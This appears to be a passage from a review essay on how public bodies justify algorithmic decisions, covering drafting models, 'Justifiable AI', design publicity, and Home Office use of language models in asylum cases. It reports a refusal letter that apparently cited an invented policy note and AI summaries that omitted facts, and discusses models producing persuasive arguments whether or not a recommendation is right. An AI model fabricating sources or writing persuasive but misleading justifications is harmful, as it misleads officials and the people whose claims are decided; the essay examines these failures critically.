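Caseworkers often start from an earlier decision in a similar case and adapt its wording. The Copenhagen scholars think a model could draft decisions in much the same way, for officials to finish. They worry that practice would then stop changing. If doctors began to diagnose a condition differently, so that it came to count as serious, a model trained only on older decisions would keep drafting refusals. If officials barely altered those drafts, retraining the model on the resulting decisions would mostly mean training it on its own output.

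One proposed remedy is to split the caseload at random. A model drafts some decisions, caseworkers draft the others from scratch, and a senior civil servant finalises all of them. The authority regularly retrains the model on all these decisions, so the training data keeps including work by people who know about new diagnoses and policies.

Their other remedy is the "administrative Turing test", after the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The administrative version has five steps:

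1. The authority gives the same case to a caseworker and to a model.
2. Each produces a draft decision with reasons, preferably in a fixed format so that the style doesn't give away the source.
3. A senior civil servant reads both drafts without knowing which is which.
4. The civil servant chooses the draft that decides the case more convincingly and explains it better to the citizen, then finalises and signs it.
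5. The authority adds the signed decision to the data from which the model learns.

*What's in the Box?* gives two different conditions for when an authority may use the machine's draft. The introduction allows it only when a person cannot immediately tell the two drafts apart, but the procedure itself selects the machine's draft whenever it is more convincing. These conditions can conflict. A draft might be recognisable as a machine's because it cites twelve earlier decisions where a caseworker would cite two, and it might be more convincing for the same reason.

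People tend to favour a computer's suggestion even when they have correct information that contradicts it. The blind comparison prevents this bias because the civil servant doesn't know which draft came from the computer. But if a caseworker has to draft every decision anyway, the model saves no drafting time, so an authority that wanted to save money would have to run the test on a sample of decisions.

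Passing the test also doesn't show that a decision is sound. Suppose that caseworkers would wrongly grant or refuse 60 of 1,000 claims and the model would get 50 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about three cases (0.06 × 0.05 × 1,000). In every other case at least one draft would have the right result, and an excellent civil servant could choose it. But the model learned from the caseworkers' decisions, so it will probably repeat many of their mistakes. If they share 40 mistakes, the civil servant will see two well-written drafts with the same wrong result in those 40 cases, and will have no disagreement to investigate. The signed decisions then go back into the training data.

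The test can therefore show that a model drafts worse than the staff do, but not that both make the same error. Even where the drafts disagree, the civil servant has to check the medical file to find out which is right, because a letter that misstates the number of hospital stays can be as convincing as one that gets it right.

### A second model that argues for the first

Some philosophers propose a hypothetical system, called "Justifiable AI", that generates reasons without a human draft. A primary model, which may be completely opaque, recommends a decision. A secondary model, trained on the relevant subject matter and on moral philosophy, then generates an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument need not reflect how the primary model reached its recommendation, but it should give normative reasons. For Parent A, these would be the statutory conditions and the facts that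 do or don't meet them.

In the main example, Dave has late-stage cancer, and his doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy, which might give him a few more years but would cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. Dave comes from a culture in which food is central, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy eating. The primary model recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity. Dave and Susan would learn from a causal explanation that his ethnicity influenced the recommendation, and they might reject good advice because it looked prejudiced. An argument about how much food matters to Dave would show Susan what she had overlooked.

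The example shows that a model's inputs can be proxies for what matters, and that a list of proxies is a poor guide to whether a decision is right. But it assumes that palliative care is best for Dave. Susan would not know this in advance, and many people from food-loving cultures would choose the extra years. The argument is useful mainly because Susan can check it by asking Dave.

Critics object that reasons add nothing to a good track record. Suppose system A is right 99 per cent of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80 per cent of the time and gives an argument for each output. The critics say we should follow A when the two disagree. Defenders of Justifiable AI reply that this depends on B's argument, because A is wrong in one case out of a hundred and B may have produced decisive evidence that this is the one.

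The reply is correct, but arithmetic shows how good the evidence has to be. If there are only two possible answers and the systems' mistakes are unrelated, they disagree in 206 of 1,000 cases. A is right in 198 of these and B in eight. Suppose B's arguments persuade an official in all eight cases where B is right. The official will still make more mistakes than by always following A if B's arguments also persuade them in more than eight, or about 4 per cent, of the 198 cases where B is wrong. Fluent prose can't meet that standard, because a language model writes equally fluently for right and wrong answers. A fact that the official can look up may meet it. If A treats Parent A's child as over 18 and B points to a birth certificate that shows otherwise, the official should follow B.

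A related objection is that the secondary model produces an argument whether or not the recommendation is right, so it may persuade people to accept mistakes. Defenders reply that genuine arguments keep their force even though people are poor at spotting bogus ones. They add that Justifiable AI should supplement reliability rather than replace it, and that a more reliable primary model would leave fewer mistakes to defend. They also claim that people are better at finding errors in somebody else's argument than at constructing a sound one, which is why scientists have peer review. They expect people to be able to detect a bad argument for a wrong decision, because it must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning.

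The first reply does not address the practical worry, which is how often officials using the system would be misled. The second is sensible. The third makes the wrong comparison, because the office needs to know whether officials make better decisions with the secondary model's arguments than without them. People could be better at criticising arguments than at constructing them and still decide worse when given a persuasive one. The expectation about mistakes also underestimates the risk of omission. A wrongful refusal of Parent A's claim could correctly state that the child attends school and had no hospital stay this year, but leave out the four stays last year. An official would find the error only by reading the whole file, and would have less reason to do so with a finished argument already in hand.

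Reasons that look sound in single cases can also hide inconsistency between cases. In another of the defenders' examples, a bank refuses Sam, a black applicant with a credit score of 680, and gives as its reason that his score is below 720. It typically refuses white applicants in similar circumstances only if they score below 660. Either threshold would reflect a reasonable attitude to risk, so a banker who sees one case at a time agrees with every recommendation. The defenders propose regular audits to check whether the stated reasons are consistent with each other. That seems right, but it means that even on their view, an authority can't establish that its reasons are good by examining each decision separately.

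### Language models in asylum cases

*Potentials and challenges of large language models* accepts that administrations can, in certain circumstances, use reasons generated by a language model to fulfil their duty, but stresses that officials must be able to oversee the system effectively. Speed is one attraction of using these models. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* that the average time to evaluate an application fell by over 20 per cent in an initiative called ReClaim.

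The British Home Office, the interior ministry, uses language models in asylum cases, and its practice gives some idea of how much oversight to expect. One tool summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview and another answers officials' questions about country policy. They supply much of what goes into a refusal letter, namely the facts of the case and the conditions in the claimant's country, though neither drafts the letter. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the campaign group Open Rights Group published in October 2026, draws on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information requests. In the Home Office's pilot, 9 per cent of the interview summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and the evaluators removed them. The ministry still gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. From April to July its experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries.

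Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22 per cent) failed. If the Home Office chose them at random, the true failure rate is probably between about 17 and 28 per cent. The pilot and the later checks may have used different standards, so the tool has not necessarily got worse. But either failure rate would be worrying if officials relied on the summary without going back to the transcript. The claimant is best placed to notice a missing fact and may correct the record of the interview but, according to Illingworth, never sees the summary.

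Open Rights Group also found that the Home Office does not tell claimants when it uses the tools. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that three barristers commissioned by the group concluded that aspects of the Home Office's use of the tools are likely to be unlawful, particularly the failure to inform claimants. Their opinion is legal advice to a campaign group, not a ruling.

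A case from July 2026 concerned a Home Office letter refusing asylum to a woman who believed that her husband, a powerful man with a criminal conviction, would kill her if she returned to Morocco. The Home Office said that Morocco offered women in her position sufficient protection, and cited one of its own country policy notes (CPINs), dated July 2021. The judge who heard her first appeal relied on the note, according to Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum*. On a further appeal, an Upper Tribunal judge concluded that "no such CPIN has ever existed". The Home Office's own country information team could not confirm that the note existed, according to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*. The Upper Tribunal judge thought the letter looked like the work of a language model, though nobody has confirmed this.

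The letter had the form that case reasons should have, whoever or whatever wrote it. It convinced the first judge, which counts against any test that relies on how convincing a draft is. But the case also supports giving reasons, because the letter named a document that somebody could look for, which a risk score alone would not have done.

The same tribunal now requires such a check from lawyers. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal dealt with lawyers whose use of AI had led to false citations, and it has since changed the form for starting a judicial review. Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools* explains that lawyers must confirm that each authority they cite exists, can be found from the citation, and supports their point. The Home Office could easily apply the same three checks to the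 documents cited in its refusal letters. The checks would have caught the missing policy note, but not a fact that a summary had left out.

An Austrian bill would allow authorities to issue binding decisions that nobody has reviewed, and it does not exclude language models. *No human required*, a September 2026 account by the campaign group epicenter.works, lists the bill's four safeguards: traceability, a testing phase, the ability to intervene, and continuing checks. None of these requires an official to read a particular decision before it goes out. The person affected would have two weeks to challenge the decision, while the authority could revoke it on its own initiative for up to two months. If a decision contained an invented document, the recipient might be the first person to read it, and would have to discover the error within those two weeks to challenge it.

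## The case for justifying the system by its goals and trade-offs

Even if a public body gave every applicant sound reasons for the decision in their case, it would not have shown whether the system as a whole is worth having. Some philosophers and political theorists therefore think that it should above all justify the system by its goals and trade-offs, which it can do even if nobody can trace how the model gets from input to output.

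### The four disclosures of design publicity

The most detailed proposal comes from Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*. They point out that people often explain an artefact by its purpose. We can say that a chair has a flat seat and three or four legs because its maker wanted it to be comfortable and stable, without explaining the mechanics. The fraud model was also built for a purpose, so we can explain it the same way. "Design publicity" means telling the public enough about a system's design and use for people to judge whether its decisions are justified. A public body would have to disclose the system's goal, how the builders turned that goal into something measurable, how well the system performs, and proof that the body applies the system consistently.

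The benefits office aims to pay housing benefit to the people entitled to it by statute. Loi and colleagues count moral limits as goals too, so the office would also list troubling few honest claimants and not singling out one part of town. The model's builders and the office's managers should have the same goal. If the supplier designed the model to recover as much money as possible, but the managers bought it to catch fraud, the office would be pursuing an aim that none of its managers had chosen.

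Turning a goal into something measurable requires choices. An airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose could count as lost everyone who brings in no revenue for a year. But some of them may have flown on free promotional tickets, so the airline might count only people who neither paid nor flew. Likewise, the benefits office could train its model to predict confirmed fraud or any overpayment, but a model that predicts overpayments would also flag people who had misread a form. The office would have to disclose this choice, along with its cost ratio and its definition of fairness, since a model often can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

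Loi and colleagues give the example of a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor counts admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent spectator, and so trains the system to make as few mistakes as possible. Security experts could object that admitting a terrorist is far worse. If one visitor in a million is a terrorist, and the system recognises him but wrongly stops one in 10,000 of the others, it makes about 100 mistakes per million visitors. Letting everybody in would produce only one mistake, so by the vendor's own measure the stadium would do better without the system, even though it would then admit the terrorist.

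To disclose performance, the benefits office has to collect data it might not otherwise have. Suppose it processes 10,000 claims a year and investigates the 500 that score above 0.60. It finds fraud in 200 and nothing wrong with the other 300. These figures don't show how much fraud was missed, so the office also checks a random tenth of the remaining 9,500 claims and finds ten frauds, which suggests about 100 among all 9,500. The model therefore catches roughly two-thirds of the fraud, although the estimate is based on only ten cases, so the number missed could easily be 50 or 180.

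The office also has to report how it treats different groups. If half of the roughly 9,700 honest claimants live in one district, and 240 of the 300 needless investigations happen there, an honest claimant in that district has about a 5 per cent chance of being investigated, compared with 1.2 per cent elsewhere. A counterfactual explanation of a single score would not reveal this, especially if the model uses proxies for district instead of district data. Counterfactuals can also raise false suspicions. Builders sometimes include race in a model to equalise its error rates between groups, but a person who learned that a different race would have changed their result would naturally suspect that the model used race to treat groups unequally.

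The office can use software to prove that it scores everyone by the same rule without revealing the rule. Loi and colleagues rely here on 2017 work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and others. Roughly, the office would publish a digital fingerprint of the model before using it, and attach to each score a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. Retraining the model changes the rule, so a claim that scores 0.65 in March might score 0.58 in April. Loi and colleagues think that a public body should announce such changes when much is at stake, and should justify them by a considerable gain in performance. However, the proof would cover only the software. The office would still be inconsistent if officials investigated strangers who scored 0.65 but let off their neighbours with the same score.

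Justifying a system by its goals and trade-offs depends on good records. Brauneis and Goodman (2018), in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, conclude that public algorithms will be transparent enough only if contractors tell governments enough about how they developed the system, and governments record their objectives and how they implemented and validated it. They argue that trade secrecy is a smaller obstacle than people assume, because meaningful transparency doesn't usually require releasing the code.

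Loi and colleagues want a public body to state its choices openly, so that others can object and the body can revise them. They don't expect it to get every choice right.

### Whether a mistaken decision can be just

In the example, 300 honest people went through an investigation. Loi and colleagues argue that all of a system's decisions, including the mistaken ones, are justified if its goals are justifiable, it achieves them to a justifiable degree, and the public body applies it consistently.

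Their argument begins with unavoidable errors. The information needed to prevent them may not exist, may cost too much, or may require invading people's privacy. Some outcomes also depend on people's later choices, such as whether someone on parole reoffends. If a decision were just only when the prediction behind it was correct, no public body could be confident of acting justly on a prediction.

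Loi and colleagues find an alternative in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls regards people's shares of income as just if they result from just institutions that officials administer impartially, even if the shares do not fit a pattern such as equality or proportion to each person's contribution. The institutions must satisfy principles about their general effects. For example, economic institutions as a whole must make the prospects of the worst-off group as good as possible. Loi and colleagues treat an algorithm as an institution of this kind. Its design goals take the place of Rawls's principles, its measured performance shows whether it satisfies them, and consistent use takes the place of impartial administration.

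Suppose the claimant who scored 0.65 is honest. She might accept all this and still ask why the office can't make an exception for her. Loi and colleagues answer with the example of a hospital that allocates a scarce life-saving resource at random. When the head physician's son needs it, the person in charge recognises him, ignores the draw and gives it to him. This fails to respect the other patients as equals. And if the hospital made the same exception for everyone who wanted one, the draw would no longer achieve anything. In the benefits office, all 500 people with high scores would like to avoid an investigation, including the 200 who committed fraud, and the office can't tell which of them are honest until it has investigated.

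That answer is good enough for someone who merely asks for an exception, but not for someone who has evidence. If she has the document showing that she left the second address before she claimed, the office can correct her file, and her score falls below the threshold. This is consistent, because the office would do the same for anyone with such a document. The case is harder if her evidence is something the model doesn't take into account, such as a letter from a women's refuge explaining why she kept the address secret. The office could then help her only by setting the score aside. It can do this without favouritism if everyone has the same right to appeal to an official, but then it has to justify the model and the appeals procedure together.

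The comparison with Rawls also has a limit. In his theory, only fair rules determine how much income a particular person ought to have. But a statute determines whether a claimant is entitled to housing benefit, whatever the office concludes. Rawls treats criminal trials differently for a similar reason. A court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, which he calls a miscarriage of justice even when nobody is at fault.

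The procedural argument can therefore support the decision to investigate an honest claimant, because the office had to act before it knew the truth. It doesn't support keeping her money after a mistaken finding of fraud, even if such mistakes are rare. If she lives in the district where honest people face four times the usual risk, she can also object to the investigation itself. Loi and colleagues accept that an office can apply a discriminatory rule with perfect consistency.

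### Trusting a system that nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model that nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and justifiable. They compare it to paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust medicines largely because of clinical trials and because they believe regulators care about patients' safety. Understanding a system can even reduce trust in it. If patients learned that an otherwise fair and simple rule for allocating organs marked people down for driving a red sports car, they would trust it less.

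The comparison with paracetamol shows that people can reasonably trust something without a causal explanation, but paracetamol has advantages that few public systems share. Patients can tell whether a headache has gone, whereas the benefits office learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates. Without random checks, it can't know how reliable its model is. A person who takes a painkiller also accepts the risk for her own benefit. An honest claimant under investigation hasn't chosen the risk, and other people receive most of the benefit.

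Babic and colleagues can accept this last point because they require the system to distribute its expected benefits and harms in an ethically acceptable way, as well as to be reliable. They imagine a flu outbreak in which doctors give priority to the sickest patients, and a Black patient is four times as likely as a white patient to go without treatment. The rule may still be a good one if white patients are sicker, but it probably isn't if the doctors' measure of sickness often misses illness in Black patients. If the doctors then decided to treat the poorest patients first to even out the racial totals, they would still have to explain why they changed the rule halfway through the outbreak.

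In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) also think governments can use models that nobody can fully explain, but their argument is about American law. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets outsiders see what the government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires the government to give reasons. In their view, neither comes close to requiring total transparency. An agency that uses machine learning responsibly can meet the legal demand for reasons by explaining the model's purpose, design and basic functioning. For example, a benefits agency could explain that its model predicts fraud, how it built and validated the model, and broadly how the model turns a file into a score. It would not have to show why an undeclared address makes fraud more likely. Often it couldn't, because such models predict outcomes without identifying their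 causes, as Coglianese and Lehr note.

When they wrote, officials in the United States used most government models only for advice, for example on which restaurants to inspect or which tax returns to audit. A general account of the system may well be enough for a decision to inspect a restaurant, but it would not satisfy the European duties to give reasons or help Parent A contest her refusal.

### Reasons that citizens can judge

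In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk accepts that Coglianese and Lehr may be right about existing law, but she thinks democratic accountability requires more. Citizens should be able to challenge how a system exercises power and hold accountable the people responsible for it. To do this, they need explanations that ordinary people can understand, that give reasons why the system is right or fair (normative), and that cover the whole system and its effects on society (systemic).

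Pamuk lists five things a government could justify: the decision in one case, the rule that produced it, the choice of what the system should optimise, how the builders trained it to do so, and its effects on different groups. Counterfactuals and technical disclosures mainly concern the individual decision and the rule. She wants governments to concentrate on the other three. One reason is that even an accurate account of a rule may make no sense to people. A parent might learn that her postcode and shopping habits raised her child's risk score and still not understand why anyone would think the decision was right. The experts may not know either, but officials can still explain what they wanted the system to achieve and what they gave up for it.

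She compares introducing a machine-learning system to passing a new budget or changing welfare rules, because it too creates winners and losers. Existing law can't settle whether the resulting distribution is fair, so citizens should judge it by political standards. The officials who buy and use the system have to defend it, and they may appeal to their own party's values without convincing everyone. Legislators, journalists, protesters and people at public hearings can then question them. If the answers are bad enough, officials may have to abandon the system or resign, as happened after the dispute over England's 2020 exam grades.

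Loi and colleagues want people to judge a system from an impartial standpoint, whereas Pamuk expects them to judge it as citizens with interests and political allegiances. Pamuk's approach is more realistic, but it makes the result depend on who has political influence.

### The Allegheny tool and the risk of dependence

Pamuk thinks counterfactual explanations can make people dependent on the state. Her example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses when somebody reports that a child may be at risk. The tool calculates a risk score from linked records of things such as earlier contact with child welfare services, disability, homelessness and time in jail. The staff who take the calls use the score and their own judgement to decide whether to send an investigator.

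Pamuk imagines a tool like this that also tells parents how to keep a child or get one back. It might tell them to arrive on time for appointments, stop drinking, get mental health treatment or move house. She accepts that correct advice would help parents get what they want. But it would also give the state power over how they live, because parents who might lose a child can hardly refuse. Designers also have to choose which of the many changes that would lower the score to recommend. They are being paternalistic if they choose what they think is best for the family, but they don't properly consider the family's interests if they choose the smallest change or a random one.

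Pamuk thinks a machine's advice to parents is worse than the instructions social workers already give them, because parents can't argue with the machine and may not see what its advice has to do with their child. She adds that when parents follow the advice, their behaviour fits the model's patterns better, which makes the model more accurate and harder to reform.

This is a good argument against giving parents only a counterfactual, but a weaker one against counterfactuals in general. The state's power to remove a child comes from the law, and parents who receive no advice are just as subject to it and know less about what to do. Some advice is also harmless. A benefits office that tells a claimant to send a missing document isn't controlling her life, because the document bears on whether she is entitled to the money. Telling a mother to move because her postcode raises a score is different,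 since the move may do nothing for the child. A public body could restrict its advice to changes that matter under the statute, but it would have to know its case reasons to do so.

Pamuk also discusses the actual Allegheny tool, which is unusually open. A team from the Auckland University of Technology developed it with the county, which released much of its data and information about the method. The county also commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study. Researchers still disagree about the results. The designers reported that the tool reduced racial bias, and the commissioned evaluation of its impact found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, which were smaller in practice only because staff distrusted its recommendations. Another critic argued that the tool discriminates against the poor.

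By the standards of design publicity, the county did well on method and performance. But according to Pamuk, county officials did not publicly defend the county's goals and trade-offs in a forum that the affected families could reach. Such a forum could have made officials say which disparities they were trying to reduce, and how many needless investigations they would accept to find one more child in danger. Researchers would still have to establish whether the tool reduces racial disparities, since that is largely a question of fact.

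### Catch and Revoke

In March 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy under which the State Department would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of students whose posts matched. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. According to Pamuk, the government at first cited a 1952 immigration statute and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. It did not show students the evidence against them or explain how it used the tool, so the public could not tell how many revocations depended on AI.

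Pamuk considers what different explanations would have achieved. A student given a counterfactual explanation might have learned that she would have kept her visa if she had removed the phrase "from the river to the sea" from her posts. Other students would have learned which words to avoid, and the government would have gained more power over what they say. A technical disclosure might have shown that verses from the Quran counted heavily in the tool's decisions. People would then have suspected bias but could not have known whether the context provided a legitimate explanation.

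A system-level justification would have required the government to explain how it defined "pro-Hamas" and "terrorist", whose posts it used to train the tool, and whether it treated all terrorist groups alike. The government would also have had to report the effects on students of different nationalities and explain how it weighed wrongly revoking a visa against letting a terrorist sympathiser stay. Pamuk thinks the public could have used this information to challenge the policy on grounds such as free speech and discrimination.

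That seems right, but the case also exposes a weakness in her proposal. Foreign students can't vote in the United States. A government could say openly that it would rather revoke ten visas wrongly than miss one sympathiser, and most voters might agree, since none of them would lose a visa. Pamuk says political accountability should supplement legal challenges to rights violations, not replace them. But to bring a legal challenge, a student needs to know which post the government held against her.

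### Who chooses the values

Babic and colleagues are wary of leaving moral questions to popular opinion. They criticise the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, for drawing moral conclusions from the most common answers. Slavery, for example, was wrong however many people supported it. One of them has argued instead for what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Babic and colleagues also think people should do this reasoning themselves, at least for now, whereas the defenders of Justifiable AI would have a second model generate the arguments.

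This conflicts with Pamuk's view less than it seems to. Citizens can have the authority to choose a cost ratio and still choose a bad one, just as a parliament can pass an unjust law. But careful moral reasoning often leaves several acceptable answers. It probably does when the question is whether four or six needless investigations are as bad as one missed fraud, and somebody needs the authority to choose. Babic and colleagues leave open how to balance competing moral theories, so they don't offer a replacement for Pamuk's political process.

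In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) proposes involving citizens earlier, by having them help write the principles on which developers train AI systems. The proposal adapts Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed for language models. The company writes a list of principles, trains the model to revise its answers to follow them, and rewards answers that comply. Abiri objects that a private company has no democratic authority to choose these principles. The public version begins with a public education campaign, after which citizens submit proposals through hearings and consultations. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and other representatives then drafts the text in private, and the public or an elected body ratifies it.

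"AI courts" would then decide how the principles apply to particular cases. For instance, a court might rule that a lending system broke a fairness principle by refusing qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than similar white applicants. Developers would use such rulings to train later models. The law would require this training for all powerful models in the country, including private ones, or give developers strong incentives to do it.

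Abiri calls this a thought experiment, and it assumes that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim. The approach would suit some public systems better than others. A language model that drafts refusal letters could learn from written principles, but the benefits office's fraud model learns from old files and can't interpret a text. Citizens could still choose that model's goal and cost ratio, although they couldn't derive the ratio from a general principle of fairness. Because the drafting takes place in private, the experts might make many of the difficult choices.

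The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* also favours direct participation and community control over supervision by experts. It adds that companies selling AI tools to governments should have their own disclosure duties. This would help with a problem Pamuk raises, that officials often don't understand the systems they buy and depend on the supplier to explain them.

### Whether the person is also owed case reasons

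Loi and colleagues hold that justifying the system also justifies each decision, provided that the public body applies the system consistently. No separate argument about the person concerned is needed, on their view, though they don't claim that design publicity does everything that other explanations do. Pamuk holds that the justification is owed to the public, and she distinguishes it from proposals for an individual right to explanation. Abiri concedes that published principles do little to make individual decisions less opaque, but suggests that a model could cite the earlier rulings it relied on.

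Babic and colleagues give the individual a stronger claim to a justification. They think it would make no sense to justify every prediction in automated financial trading, but that people may have a right to a justification when a sensitive decision distributes something scarce, such as medical care. Between these extremes, a public body could provide a justification on request, much as courts hear appeals. They argue that people can challenge an authority's use of power more easily when it has to state its grounds, and that respect for a patient who is refused care requires a morally sensible account of the refusal, even if the account doesn't change the decision.

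There is also a practical reason, which applies even to a well-designed system. If the benefits office stops paying the claimant who had been living in a refuge, its published error rates might help her campaign for a fairer system. But unless the office tells her that the undeclared address was the reason, she won't know that the letter from the refuge could get her payments back.

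## Whether citizens are owed an explanation or tested results

The claimant who had lived in a refuge would benefit from an explanation, but that doesn't show that she has a right to one, or that explanations would help claimants more than a system that made fewer mistakes. Some philosophers argue that public bodies owe citizens explanations however well their systems work. Others would put the effort into testing what the systems do.

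### From legitimate power to explanation

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) begins by defining power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. A benefits office has this power over claimants. It also governs them, because it applies and enforces an institution's rules.

Such power is in tension with individual liberty, equality between citizens, and a community's control over its own affairs. Good results might outweigh these objections, but Lazar thinks a government should try to remove them. To do so, it has to use its power in the right way ("procedural legitimacy") and have the right to use it ("proper authority"). Procedural legitimacy requires limits on what officials may do, rules that people can know in advance, consistent treatment, a chance to answer the evidence, and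 a way to hold officials to these requirements. Proper authority to govern comes from the people through democratic procedures.

Lazar's next step is what he calls the publicity requirement, that citizens must be able to tell whether those who govern them meet these standards. The reason is partly practical, since nobody can hold an office to rules without knowing whether it follows them. But Lazar also thinks that power exercised in secret can't be fully legitimate. He compares authorising a government to giving consent, which counts for little when people don't know what they are consenting to. In one example, a town appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. The town's attempt to give the constables authority fails, because they can't back up their claim to it. If a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, Lazar doubts that the passer-by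 has any reason to obey.

Citizens can tell whether an office uses its power properly only if they can find out how it makes decisions and who makes them, so the office must be able to explain both.

The example of the litter constables gives Lazar less support than his argument needs. A badge and a public register would solve the town's problem without explaining how the software picked the constables. The duty to explain decisions depends more on the practical need to check whether officials follow the rules.

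Lazar thinks officials owe these explanations mainly to the whole political community. If an office without proper authority correctly refuses an application, the applicant may have no complaint, but everyone else does, because citizens together have a right to determine who governs them. An office therefore has to be able to provide an explanation that a reasonably competent citizen could use, but it doesn't have to write one for every decision. An explanation of the whole system is often enough.

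Lazar asks for an explanation that is partly causal and partly value-based, not for the technical workings of a neural network. The benefits office's fraud model illustrates this kind of explanation.

| What the office must be able to explain | Kind of explanation | For the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| The rules it applied, and how it adapted them to the software | Value-based | Why a score above 0.60 counts as grounds for an investigation |
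| The data behind the model | Causal | Which past investigations it learned from |
| Whether like cases get like results | Causal | What the score would be if only the claimant's ethnicity were different |
| How robust the result is | Causal | Whether a trivial change to the file would reverse it |
| What counted in the decision, and whether it should have | Both | Whether an undeclared address is a sign of fraud or of something else |
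| What each person contributed | Causal | Who chose the data and who set the threshold |
| Who authorised those people | Value-based | The chain from the supplier's contract back to the statute |
| The value judgements in the design | Value-based | The cost ratio |

Meeting the demand for robustness takes much more than an accuracy figure. Suppose the office could have bought either of two equally accurate models, one that scores a claimant at 0.65 and another that scores her at 0.52. If it chose arbitrarily, it has no good answer when she asks why it is investigating her and not somebody else.

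Tracing authority matters most when governments outsource. Lazar's example is online copyright, which governments have largely left platforms to enforce. A platform is typically safe from liability if it promptly blocks pirated material, so its software tends to block too much. The companies are in effect rewriting copyright law without authorisation. A supplier that chose the benefits office's threshold would be in a similar position.

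Lazar thinks officials cannot meet the publicity requirement just by showing that their decisions are right, because citizens would still not know how the officials reached the decisions or whether they had the authority to make them. This criticism only partly applies to design publicity, because design publicity requires proof of consistent use.

### A right to speak up for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from the individual affected by a decision. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, and used its results to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody who could explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

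Vredenburgh answers that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This matters most in institutions that people can't avoid and where others have authority over them, such as courts and welfare agencies. She argues that the interest is important enough to support a right, that explanations protect it better than anything else would, and that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear the burden.

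To influence or contest a rule, people need to know what it is and the main reasons for it. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. If it had only asked whether internet providers should treat all data equally, many people would not have understood the question, let alone known what to consider.

People need causal explanations to plan ahead, but not explanations of the model. Vredenburgh wants population-level explanations, which generalise about what tends to cause the outcome the decision-maker cares about. A lender, for example, would tell applicants what generally leads people to repay loans and which of these factors its rules favour.

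A population-level explanation can give better advice than a counterfactual. Suppose a lender's model gives lower scores to people who shop at discount stores, because they default more often. The counterfactual would imply that an applicant should shop elsewhere, which would raise her score but make her no more likely to repay. The population-level explanation might be that people with smaller debts repay more reliably. But if the size of her debts has little effect on her score, she could pay them down, become a safer borrower and still be refused. She therefore also needs an accurate account of what raises her score. Vredenburgh accepts high-level descriptions of the rules, which experts can obtain for a complex model by building a simpler one that imitates it. Rudin's objection to such imitations is that the reader can't tell where they differ from the original model.

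Vredenburgh argues that the standard for explanations depends on what is at stake. When an institution imposes serious harms or distributes entitlements, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply. For benefits such as jobs, rougher explanations may be enough if all applicants are equally able to use them.

Few people have the time or training to use even a good explanation, so Vredenburgh proposes giving them free access to experts and advocates. When Indiana piloted automated welfare eligibility, people received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which document or signature was missing. Because the experts would see many cases, they could also notice patterns that a single claimant would miss.

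### Whether a machine's decision can be public at all

Some democratic theorists object more strongly that machine learning, by its nature, tends to fail the publicity requirement. They build on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that people have an interest both in being treated as equals and in seeing that they are. For citizens to see this, officials must have case reasons, based on democratically made law, for each decision and must make those reasons accessible.

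The theorists doubt that machine learning can do either. The police may fine a driver for speeding, but not for owning a model of sports car whose drivers often speed. A risk score is uncomfortably like a fine for owning the car, because it measures how closely a defendant resembles people who reoffended and were caught. If the police catch some groups more often than others, the scores will reflect that. The defendant may also be unable to find out which similarities the score is based on.

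This is a good argument against punishing someone or refusing a benefit because of a score. It is weaker against using a score to choose whom to investigate, since investigators have to start from likelihoods. The theorists also concede that a camera's match between a face and a driving licence needs no explanation, since nobody expects one when a police officer makes the match. They even accept opaque models if the public body gives public reasons for introducing them and appeal bodies don't use them. In practice, this means justifying the system as a whole and letting people appeal to a human.

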